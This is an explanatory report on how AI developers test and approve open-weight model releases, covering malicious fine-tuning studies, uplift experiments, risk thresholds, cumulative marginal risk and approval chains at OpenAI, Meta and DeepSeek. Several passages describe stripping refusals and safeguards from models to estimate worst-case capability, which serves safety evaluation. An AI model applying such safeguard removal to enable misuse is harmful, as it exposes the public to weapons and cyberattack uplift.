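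The researchers gave several reasons why the attack gained so much less here than in biology. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. A browser also helped little, because even after training, the model didn't try to search in 74% of cases, and searching turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as giving up too soon on a good approach or waiting too long for a slow command. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks, and a few more exercises did not correct these faults.

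To raise the scores, the team also trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, and had the model propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four points.

A real attacker might simply try many times. To estimate how far this would go, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and p is the chance of success on a single attempt. If α were 1, the attempts would be independent. A smaller α means that a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way, so retrying helps less. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be acceptable to someone searching published code for flaws on their own machine, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably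 attract attention.

### Meta's experiments with people

Meta had earlier tried a different approach, measuring how much the model helped people. It described two such "uplift" studies in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its July 2024 paper on the family that included Llama 3.1 405B.

In the first, 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices, attempted simulated cyberattacks. Each volunteer did one exercise with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-weight model. Neither group got significantly further with the model.

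This result is somewhat more convincing because everyone used the model in the second exercise, when practice from the first should have made the model look more helpful than it was. But if the second exercise was slightly harder, that could have hidden a real benefit. With 31 people in each group, Meta could also have missed a modest effect.

In the second study, teams of two had six hours to write a fictional plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no relevant training and others had some. One set of teams used only the internet, while the other also had Llama 3, equipped with web search, a collection of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, and found no significant advantage for the teams with Llama 3. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of helping such attacks.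 It reported checking statistically that its sample was large enough, but did not state how many teams took part.

A company needs to know whether someone with the model could do more harm than someone without it. These studies come closer to answering that than benchmarks do, because a benchmark cannot show whether a beginner would understand the model's advice or notice its errors. But six hours is much shorter than the months a real plot might take, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

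Meta's paper describes no attempt to fine-tune the models as an attacker would, which is the bigger weakness for an open release. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, outside researchers Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues later removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, then tested them on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the safeguards increased dangerous capabilities substantially, and more so in larger models. The volunteers had used the largest of these, the 405-billion-weight model, so testing it with safeguards in place could mislead the most.

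The ideal test would probably combine the two methods by giving volunteers a maliciously fine-tuned model and enough time to learn to use it. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and the company would need to keep the altered model secure.

### Inkling and DeepSeek

Before releasing Inkling in July 2026, Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities, alongside its internal tests and the work of four outside organisations. This was malicious fine-tuning, though the company did not call it that, and it came less than a year after OpenAI used the method.

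Thinking Machines ran three sets of internal tests on Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. The first measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second included plain requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model used tools. In the third, testers paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound, to see whether the models could tell the two apart or simply refused anything suspicious. In all three sets, the company found that its models performed much like other open-weight models.

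Inkling accepts images and audio, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), so an attacker could show it a photograph of a failed experiment. The fine-tuning study therefore could not rely on good results from text questions alone. OpenAI's study did not have this problem because gpt-oss handles only text, and OpenAI expected that to limit its use in laboratory work that depends on seeing things.

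DeepSeek tests its models without the filters that protect its hosted service. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it rated the model's safety as moderate without these filters, comparable to a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably higher with them. Only the first rating applies to people who download the weights.

Testing a model without its hosted filters is a much weaker test than malicious fine-tuning, because the model keeps its trained refusals. It simulates someone who downloads the weights and uses them unchanged. DeepSeek acknowledged in the same paper that others could fine-tune a public model and weaken its built-in protections.

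### What these tests can miss

OpenAI called its study a worst-case estimate, but it wrote in the model card that its cybersecurity scores were probably lower bounds on what gpt-oss could do. The researchers had limited data. Their hacking exercises, for instance, included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had improved results by dividing a long task among several agents.

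The attack also didn't try to restore the biology data that OpenAI had left out of training. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several other biology collections. To see whether the halving mattered, it removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount, and compared them. They performed about equally on biology, which suggests that an attacker would gain little by restoring the missing half. The researchers thought that restoring the hazardous documents might still help, but they did not test this.

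Some people could also do more than the imagined attacker. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publishes the result. The start-up would mean no harm, but a malicious user could build on its work and avoid most of the cost and the need for expertise. OpenAI's assumptions excluded this case, and the company did not ask METR to consider it.

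Attackers may also have better tools later. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI's models improved on capture-the-flag exercises from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The figures show how quickly the help available to an attacker can change, though they come from new models and so do not show that anyone could improve gpt-oss as much. OpenAI's attempt to teach gpt-oss with examples from a forerunner of o3 failed, but someone could repeat it with examples from a far better model.

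The same is true in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a later OpenAI model a score of about 54% on a virology test. Human experts averaged 22% on the original version of that test. In 2025, it was reassuring that the attacked version of gpt-oss did no better than o3, because o3 was among the strongest models then available. The same comparison would be much less informative today.

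Progress also makes an old release less attractive to attackers. Someone planning misuse in late 2026 would probably start from a newer open model than gpt-oss. OpenAI's estimate therefore matters most for the period when gpt-oss was one of the best starting points, though nobody could have known in August 2025 how long that period would last.

The hardest problem is judging how test scores relate to harm. Most of the biology tests use harmless questions that resemble steps in making a weapon. A model can answer them well and still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, which depends partly on manual skill. A low score is more informative than a high one, at least if the developer has tried hard to raise it, because a model that cannot find an error in a written procedure is unlikely to guide someone reliably through a real one.

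Scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they compared models only by score, although the cost of running or fine-tuning a model might matter too. This could matter for gpt-oss, because the 120b version runs on a single high-end chip, while DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, needs several. Two models with equal scores may therefore differ a good deal in how many people can misuse them.

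### When an old test covers a new model

Malicious fine-tuning takes time and computing power, so companies have reason not to repeat it for every version of a model. On 29 October 2025, less than three months after gpt-oss, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check whether content breaks a written policy. It made them by fine-tuning the two gpt-oss models.

OpenAI did not run a new worst-case study for its gpt-oss-safeguard models. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) argues that the earlier study still applied because OpenAI had trained the new models without additional biological or cybersecurity data. OpenAI did test how the models behaved in ordinary conversation, since people might use them as chatbots against its advice.

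The reasoning is convincing in this case. An attacker who wanted a dangerous biology model could already download gpt-oss, and the new version, trained to apply content policies, would not give them a better starting point. It also came out so soon after gpt-oss that the available attack methods had probably changed little.

A worst-case test can become outdated even if the developer adds no new biology or hacking data. When gpt-oss failed at hacking exercises, it was mostly because it managed long tasks badly, which a developer could correct with ordinary programming work. Mistral Large 4, for example, became much better at command-line work during its preview, so a worst-case cybersecurity test from the first day would have been a poor guide to the released model, even if Mistral had added no hacking data.

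## The standard a model must meet before its weights are published

A company can judge a model's test results in two ways before publishing the weights. Reviewers can check whether the model crosses a risk threshold (an absolute test), or they can estimate its marginal risk by comparing it with reference models, the existing models that people could use instead (a relative test).

The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose ten downloadable models can already coach a beginner through making a known pathogen. An eleventh adds little, so it passes the relative test, but it exceeds any sensible threshold. Conversely, a model that hacks far better than every public rival fails the relative test but may still be too weak to cause a catastrophe. A company that uses both tests needs to decide which one prevails.

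### How OpenAI used both tests for gpt-oss

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of harm on that scale, so a model that helps a criminal lock one hospital's files can fall well below it. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. In cybersecurity, it must be able to automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

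OpenAI can still offer a "High" model through hosted access, as it did with ChatGPT agent, but the framework requires robust safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. A downloadable model cannot meet that condition, because users can remove its safeguards. The framework also requires security controls to stop the weights of "High" models from leaking, and publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of those controls. The framework therefore effectively bans open release of "High" models, at least until someone invents safeguards that attackers cannot remove.

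That made the result of the malicious fine-tuning decisive. If an attacker could have pushed gpt-oss over the threshold with some extra training, OpenAI could not have added the missing safeguards later.

OpenAI's published argument that the attacked version of gpt-oss stayed below the "High" threshold relies heavily on a comparison with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below it. The attacked gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall. This comparison saves work, but any mistake in the judgement about o3 carries over to gpt-oss. OpenAI has not published the cut-off scores that outsiders would need to check either judgement.

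Wallace and colleagues say they gave the relative test more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier launches, because OpenAI could do so little after the release. The test measures "differential harm", the change in what malicious people could do compared with existing technology. In the model card, OpenAI applied it only to biology, where it had just classed ChatGPT agent as "High", and found no significant advance.

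OpenAI's gpt-oss passed both tests, but the framework requires only the absolute one for release. A model well below "High" but far ahead of every other open model would have met that requirement, and OpenAI has not said whether it would have published such a model.

The absolute test also has a relative element. OpenAI measures a novice's gain in biology against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. The fixed date prevents a new model from looking safer just because other AI models already offer the same help. But the framework has an exception for marginal risk. If another developer releases a "High" model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it judges that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the other developer.

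### Meta's three levels

Since releasing Llama 4, Meta has rewritten its standard, the Frontier AI Framework, and published the second version in 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and, for the first time, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

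Meta starts from catastrophes it wants to prevent and writes threat scenarios, which describe how someone might use a model to cause them. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skill gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex chemical or biological work. Before any safeguards are applied, reviewers place the model at one of three levels according to how much it would help someone carry out a scenario. The table compares these levels with those in version 1.1 (Meta, 2025).

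| Level | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. *Stop development.* | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. *Develop with mitigations.* |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it. *Do not release.* | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. *Deploy with mitigations.* |
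| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift. *Release.* | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. *Deploy.* |

The instructions in italics became much softer, but the conditions behind them changed less. Version 1.1's instruction for a "High" model read like a ban, but Meta could already release such a model once mitigations had reduced its risk to moderate. Version 2 allows Meta to deploy a "High" model only on the same condition.

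The change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" may matter more. On a strict reading, a model uniquely enables an attack only if the attacker could not carry it out without that model. If two public models can each guide the same group through the same procedure, neither uniquely enables the attack, though both contribute substantially. Version 1.1 defined its thresholds mainly by what a model would uniquely enable. Version 2 keeps that wording for one way of reaching "Critical" and uses the broader phrase elsewhere.

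Meta also widened one of its cyberattack scenarios. In version 1.1, a model had to automate the complete takeover of a fully patched corporate network that followed best security practices. In version 2, a model only has to contribute substantially to breaking into a network with security typical of its kind, if the break-in causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. More models could meet that description, since many real networks are not fully patched.

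Meta also revised which catastrophes the framework covers. One requirement is that the outcome be "net new", meaning that people cannot already cause it at the same scale or cost. Version 1.1 made the comparison with "existing tools and resources", which could include AI models already on the market, so a catastrophe could have been excluded because earlier models had made it possible. Version 2 compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. OpenAI had adapted Meta's original criteria for its own framework in 2025 and excluded AI from the comparison in a similar way, and Meta's new wording closely resembles OpenAI's.

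Matching a rival's model is not enough for release at any of the three levels, but Meta still uses other companies' models for comparison. Early in a project, it chooses a reference class of comparable models, both its own and others', to anticipate risks and decide which tests to run. It tests these models too and includes the results in its reports. Under version 1.1, Meta also considered the mitigations that developers had applied to existing models of the same class when choosing its own mitigations. The corresponding passage in version 2 omits this.

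Meta uses the same risk levels for hosted and open models, but the mitigations that could bring a "High" model down to moderate differ. Filters can do this for a hosted model, while an open model would need mitigations that still work on someone else's computer. "High" is therefore nearly as restrictive for open models as it is at OpenAI. Meta also promises to update its published assessment if it moves a model from closed deployment to open release, which would apply to Muse Spark if Meta published the weights.

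### DeepSeek's comparison with rivals

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, with separate rules for hosted access and open weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek gives a model a separate level in each area and ignores its overall ranking.

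It assigns the levels by comparing the model with two sets of reference models, the strongest that anyone can download and the leading ones available only through controlled access. The fullest account of the conditions comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidx:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open model in that area. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its ordinary evaluation.
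- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open model but remains below the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain red lines, apply mitigations, preferring those that still work after release, test it without hosted safeguards and consider a staged release. Its ethics committee must also approve.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which the company records internally.

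The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They describe intolerable risks by where people use a model, where the threat comes from and which abilities would make it possible. DeepSeek starts with a relative test and adds an absolute one if the model is strong enough, while OpenAI's framework starts with the threshold.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Removing an ability before release is one of the few measures that might still work after the weights are published. Alibaba and Tencent, two other Chinese developers, have also announced they will reduce their most advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of open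 release.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek sets the levels by expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. The two weaknesses of this approach are that the result depends heavily on who makes the comparison and on which tests they choose.

刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that can but shows no inclination to. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but much less reassuring for an open one, because an attacker can change an open model's inclinations by fine-tuning it. The published accounts describe tests without hosted safeguards, but none that involve malicious fine-tuning.

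The status of the policy is also uncertain. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), an article on the Shanghai news site Guancha, reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. The article relies on copies that users had saved and gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the text, but until it republishes the policy or explains the removal, outsiders cannot be sure that the rules apply to its next model.

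### An invented example

Kestrel is an imaginary model that its developer wants to release under DeepSeek's rules. The scores below are also invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability. The table shows how the comparison works, though DeepSeek's experts would not assign a level based on a single number alone.

| Area | Kestrel | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Level |
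|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 41 | 48 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 74 | 60 | 72 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 66 | L1 |
| Average | 51.75 | 52 | 72 | not used |

Kestrel's L3 result for manipulation applies to the whole release, because the developer cannot publish only the harmless parts of a model. A reviewer who looked only at the average would rate Kestrel L1 and approve it, since on average it is slightly less dangerous than the open models. Under the L3 result, the developer would have to show a safety margin, make Kestrel less persuasive, or offer it only through hosted access, which needs separate approval.

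Now suppose another company launches a closed model that scores 80 on manipulation. Kestrel has not changed, but its score of 74 is now below the leading closed model's, so it drops to L2. The developer still has to analyse the red lines and get the committee's approval, but is no longer explicitly required to document a safety margin. If a rival also publishes an open model that scores 65 on cyberattacks, Kestrel drops to L1 on cyberattacks.

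A developer under these rules can therefore lower a model's level by waiting. This is sometimes reasonable, since defenders may have used the time to prepare for the stronger models, but the level falls even if they haven't.

### Why a small addition may still be too much

Thinking Machines released Inkling mainly because it found that the model, even with its refusals trained away, gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what comparable open models offered. However, the company wrote that such a finding is "important but not sufficient".

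One of Thinking Machines' concerns was ease of use, because a model that adds no new ability can still let many more people use an existing one. The company also expects its judgement will have to change as its models approach the frontier, because there will be fewer equivalents to point to.

The relative test has a more serious problem when many companies use it, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts would consider 60 too dangerous to publish. Seven developers release models in turn, each scoring three points higher than the last. Each developer's reviewers compare the new model with the best one already public and truthfully report that it adds little. The seventh model scores 61, though reviewers would probably have refused a single release that went from 40 to 61.

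The gpt-oss results give an idea of how large real steps can be. On TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished laboratory procedures, the attacked model led the best other open model by 7.3 points. Two more steps of that size would bring an open model to 40.3%, above the human experts' 36.4%. On ProtocolQA, the lead was 4.4 points, and six more steps of that size would bring an open model just past the stricter expert baseline of 54%. Yet Wallace and colleagues described the marginal risk over existing open models as minimal.

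These calculations are rough. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, so the true steps were probably smaller. Progress also doesn't come in equal steps, and beating experts on a written test doesn't mean a model has reached "High". Still, the calculations show that a few releases, each defensible by comparison with the last, could take open models from well below expert level to above it.

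### Can companies stop the steps from adding up?

In theory, a fixed baseline solves the problem. If every developer in the example had also applied an absolute limit of 60, the first six models would have passed and the seventh would have failed. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 and Meta's comparison with a world without general-purpose AI both use fixed baselines, so earlier releases do not make the next one look safer.

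The limit protects the public only if every capable developer has one and sets it at roughly the same level. If one company publishes a model that exceeds it, the others must either withhold models that would add little further risk or raise their own limits. OpenAI's exception for marginal risk allows it to relax its safeguards in that situation. The exception's conditions would slow a race between developers, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the most important one, that overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

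DeepSeek's policy refers to the problem directly. According to 程, its staff record five things when they estimate a risk: its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and where it comes from, the model's marginal contribution, and its cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution would at least let the people who approve releases see the slow climb. But the published accounts give no limit on it and don't explain how it affects a decision. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek would count only its own releases or everyone's. In the example of seven developers, a company that counted only its own would record three points.

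The red-line analysis is probably the better protection. Any model that raises the level of open models in one of the four areas is at least L2, so DeepSeek would have to compare it with the red lines, however small the improvement. All seven models in the example would require the analysis, and the last should fail if the red line were at 60. But the analysis is not required for L1 models. Once another company had published a model over the line, DeepSeek could rate a slightly weaker model L1 and release it without the analysis, unless its ordinary evaluation found the remaining risk unacceptable.

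Developers often reply that withholding a model achieves nothing once people can download an equivalent. Thinking Machines used a version of this argument for Inkling, pointing out that comparable or stronger models were already available and that defenders already had to contend with them. The argument is strong when a model really is no better than its rivals. In that case, withholding Inkling would deprive hospitals and small companies of a useful product without stopping attackers, who would use another model.

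The argument that an equivalent model is already available is weaker when the new model is slightly better, because the attacker then gains something, and these small gains add up. The argument also depends on what other developers do. Each of the seven developers could truthfully say that refusing alone would make little difference, but if all of them had refused, open models would have stayed at 40. Nor can the argument justify the first release over the line, because no equivalent exists at that point.

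An estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on which existing models count as equivalent. For an attacker, a closed model with the same ability is a poor substitute for an open one if its owner filters requests and closes accounts. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards or splitting a harmful request into innocent ones. That was a cautious way to estimate ability, but using it as a baseline would understate marginal risk, since few attackers could get so much from the hosted model. DeepSeek avoids this mistake by treating a match with the leading closed models as a reason for more caution.

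A better reply is that defenders improve between releases. If software companies use each new model to find and repair flaws, a model that would have been dangerous in January may do less damage in June. Thinking Machines makes this "ecosystem readiness" part of its approach but admits it does not yet know how to measure it. This reply is more convincing for cybersecurity, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, than for biology, where vaccines and detection systems take much longer.

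### How benefits enter the decision

All these companies give reasons for openness, but they consider them at different points in the decision. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for a "High" model however useful it is. Benefits can affect the decision only below that threshold, where OpenAI is free to release the model or not. Meta was more explicit in 2025, writing that it would consider both risks and benefits for any model below "Critical". Under version 2 of Meta's framework, staff list a model's expected benefits at the planning stage, and final decisions may consider factors outside the framework. This version also omits the earlier statement that Meta intended to continue releasing models openly.

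DeepSeek credits open weights with speeding up research and innovation, letting outsiders inspect models, keeping users' data under local control and reducing dependence on any one supplier. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek weighs possible misuse against the benefits to defenders, who can run an open model on their own machines and build new safety tools with it. Thinking Machines aims to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. The company favours openness, but those who want to widen access would have to show that doing so is safe.

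Companies rarely explain how they weigh benefits against risks. None of these statements specifies how much benefit would justify a given increase in the chance of a catastrophe, or identifies a case in which benefits decided the outcome. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach is not a complete release standard. It has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to account for uncertainty, or what would make it stop, and it has promised a more detailed framework.

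Nobody can reliably quantify the benefits or risks of a release, so it may be too much to expect a company to weigh them precisely, but it could still measure both against the same baseline. If it counts only the risk that a release adds to that of existing models, it should count only the added benefit too. A hospital that can already download a good model gains little from another one that is about as good. Thinking Machines argued that Inkling added no material risk because similar models were available. Their availability also reduced the benefit the company could claim for the release, except where Inkling did better than those models, such as in handling images and sound.

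## Who signs off on the release

After the tests, a company has to judge whether the model meets its standard and then decide whether to release it. Mark Zuckerberg himself decided to release Llama 2 in 2023. OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek have since published rules that assign these jobs to particular people or groups.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

Most of the rules that applied to gpt-oss are in an appendix to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Releasing a model's weights is one of the framework's examples of a change that can require a new review, even if OpenAI already offers the model through hosted access.

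OpenAI's staff first run automated tests and compare the scores with "indicative thresholds", which the company sets in advance as signs that a model may have become dangerous. They then send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report containing the results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The group also considers how reliable the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its decision. It can find that the model has crossed a risk threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as testing by outside experts.

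If a model has reached "High", the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards planned against each, and the risk that would remain with those safeguards in place. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose other conditions. For an open release, the group probably does most of its work before this stage, because a model below "High" needs no Safeguards Report and the framework effectively rules out publishing the weights of a model at "High".

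The Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm and rules on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, but it only advises on releases. "OpenAI Leadership", defined in the framework as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to accept the residual risk and go ahead with the release.

The chief executive can reject the group's advice or decide without hearing it. OpenAI added a line clarifying that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a release by failing to finish its review. Leadership also appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms and chooses the chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the chief executive could receive a recommendation that some members opposed.

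In rare cases, a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because staff learn something new about a model's safety. The group then handles the report urgently, and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. Leadership can already act without the group, so an executive in a hurry to launch a model would not need this fast track.

OpenAI promises to keep records of the reports the group receives and of the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information, so they would have a way to find out if the chief executive overruled the group. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to keep an internal record of why leadership rejected a recommendation, although it does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments. Any employee can also report a suspected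 breach of the framework. OpenAI promises to investigate such reports, but the framework does not provide for pausing a release during the investigation.

### What the gpt-oss model card confirms

The gpt-oss model card confirms the middle of this chain. It reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the malicious fine-tuning and judged the model to be below "High".

That conclusion is about the model's capability. In its account of the review, OpenAI does not report that the group recommended publishing the weights, name anyone who approved the release, or mention the board's committee. Readers have to infer the last steps from the framework.

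OpenAI also does not credit the group with its finding on marginal risk in biology, writing only "we found". The framework did not require a separate ruling on the comparison with other open models for a model below "High", so staff and executives may have made this judgement without the group, though the group may well have reviewed the comparison too.

Under the framework, Sam Altman had the final decision on gpt-oss unless he designated someone else. Altman had publicly proposed the release, so he may have approved his own proposal.

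### Whether OpenAI's board could have stopped it

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the chief executive's decisions. According to the appendix, the committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI had also announced in September 2024 that executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a launch until the company dealt with their concerns.

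The committee's power to reverse a decision is of little use once the weights are public, so to stop an open release it has to know about the decision beforehand and have time to act. The appendix does not require the committee's consent or set a waiting period between the chief executive's approval and publication. The promised briefings would help if OpenAI counts the release as a major one and briefs the committee early enough.

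The committee's power to stop a release became clearer in October 2025, a few months after gpt-oss came out. Delaware's attorney general published the conditions on which she would not object to OpenAI's restructuring. One was that the committee could halt a release even if the model's risk was within the company's own thresholds. The committee could therefore stop the release of a model that was below "High" but far ahead of every other open model.

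OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It refers to the same appendix for who approves a deployment, but adds that the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most powerful models in the European Union, oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. For the models it covers, OpenAI also promises to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes could make that reasoning fail. This record would be most useful to an open-weight reviewer before the release.

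These additions might not apply to another model of gpt-oss's size. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only models that fall under the two laws, which depend largely on how much computing the developer used in training. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If the H100 chips that trained gpt-oss-120b averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of their usual peak, the total was:

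2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 30% of the EU's threshold, and California's threshold is ten times the EU's. European regulators can also designate smaller models, but unless they do, a similar release would be reviewed only under the Preparedness Framework.

The chief executive also makes the final decision among OpenAI's staff on changes to the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which follows the same route as a recommendation on a release. For the Frontier Governance Framework, the company's lawyers oversee updates and present important ones to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors. OpenAI must publish the reasons for those updates within 30 days.

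### Meta's approvers

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework, current when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, identified the people in charge only in general terms. Meta said that after reviewers had assessed the residual risk, "a leadership team" could ask for more tests, require further mitigations or approve the release. "Senior-level decision-makers" approved the final assessment of how much the model would help an attacker. These phrases do not make clear whether they refer to the same people or include Zuckerberg.

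Version 2, from 2026, puts the Chief AI Officer, a post Alexandr Wang took up in 2025, in charge of the whole process of testing and mitigation. The Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer and carries out the assessments. Together they assign the model's risk level before Meta applies any mitigations. The research or product teams then review the assessment of residual risk, joined by staff from other disciplines if needed.

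Meta is not quite consistent about who must give final approval for deploying a model. Its section on decisions allows the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve deployment, but its section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

If the director wanted to release a model and the Chief AI Officer was undecided or had not yet seen the evidence, the director could go ahead under the passage on decisions but not under the passage on accountability. The passage on decisions refers readers to the one on accountability, so Meta may have meant that the director can handle the review but the Chief AI Officer must always agree. Or it may have meant that the Chief AI Officer can delegate the approval.

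Conversely, if the director thought a model was too dangerous and the Chief AI Officer wanted to release it, both passages would let the Chief AI Officer approve it. The director, who knows the risk assessment best, can require more tests or mitigations but has no veto, because neither passage prevents the director's superior from overruling those requirements.

A few of Meta's rules could delay a release without anyone vetoing it. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the exercises in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "High" and will not deploy it until staff have run harder and more realistic tests. For an open release, this testing must include fine-tuning. Meta also requires a risk review of every new launch across the company to verify that the promised mitigations are in place.

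An internal governance function also periodically reviews how Meta manages risk and monitors whether product teams comply. Meta's board "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance". The framework does not give the directors a vote on individual models or require anyone to tell them before Meta publishes weights. It gives Zuckerberg no specific role either, but as chief executive and controlling shareholder he could presumably overrule the Chief AI Officer.

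Meta's new wording nevertheless makes it easier to hold the company to account. If Meta released a dangerous model under version 2, outsiders could start by asking the Chief AI Officer about it, whereas under version 1.1 they would not know whom to ask. Meta has also promised that its report on each frontier model will describe the internal process behind the recommendation to deploy it.

### DeepSeek's ethics committee

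Under DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, an ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model at L2 or L3, the two higher risk levels, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Permission to offer a model online does not include permission to publish its weights.

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. It implements the risk policy and oversees how the company follows it.

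On paper, this committee has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's framework allows Altman to publish a model against the group's advice, while DeepSeek's policy forbids managers from publishing an L2 model without the committee's approval. An L3 model needs a documented safety margin as well as approval, so the committee could not properly approve one just because its members thought the benefits were large.

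The committee's power depends on the level DeepSeek assigns, because a model at L1 does not need the committee's approval. The evaluators can therefore decide whether the committee gets a vote. Suppose a model scores 54 on a test of hacking ability and the strongest open model scores 55. If the evaluators treat the one-point gap as real, the model is L1 in cybersecurity. If they treat the gap as noise and consider the models equal, it is L2 and needs the committee's approval.

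Yicai Global and ChinaTechNews describe the committee's make-up, but they do not give its voting rule, name its members, or mention a board or executive who can reverse its decisions. In practice, Liang Wenfeng, who founded and controls DeepSeek, could probably change the policy or the membership. DeepSeek published V4's weights more than seven months before it released the policy, so the policy is not evidence of who approved that model.

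### What Chinese law requires of the committee

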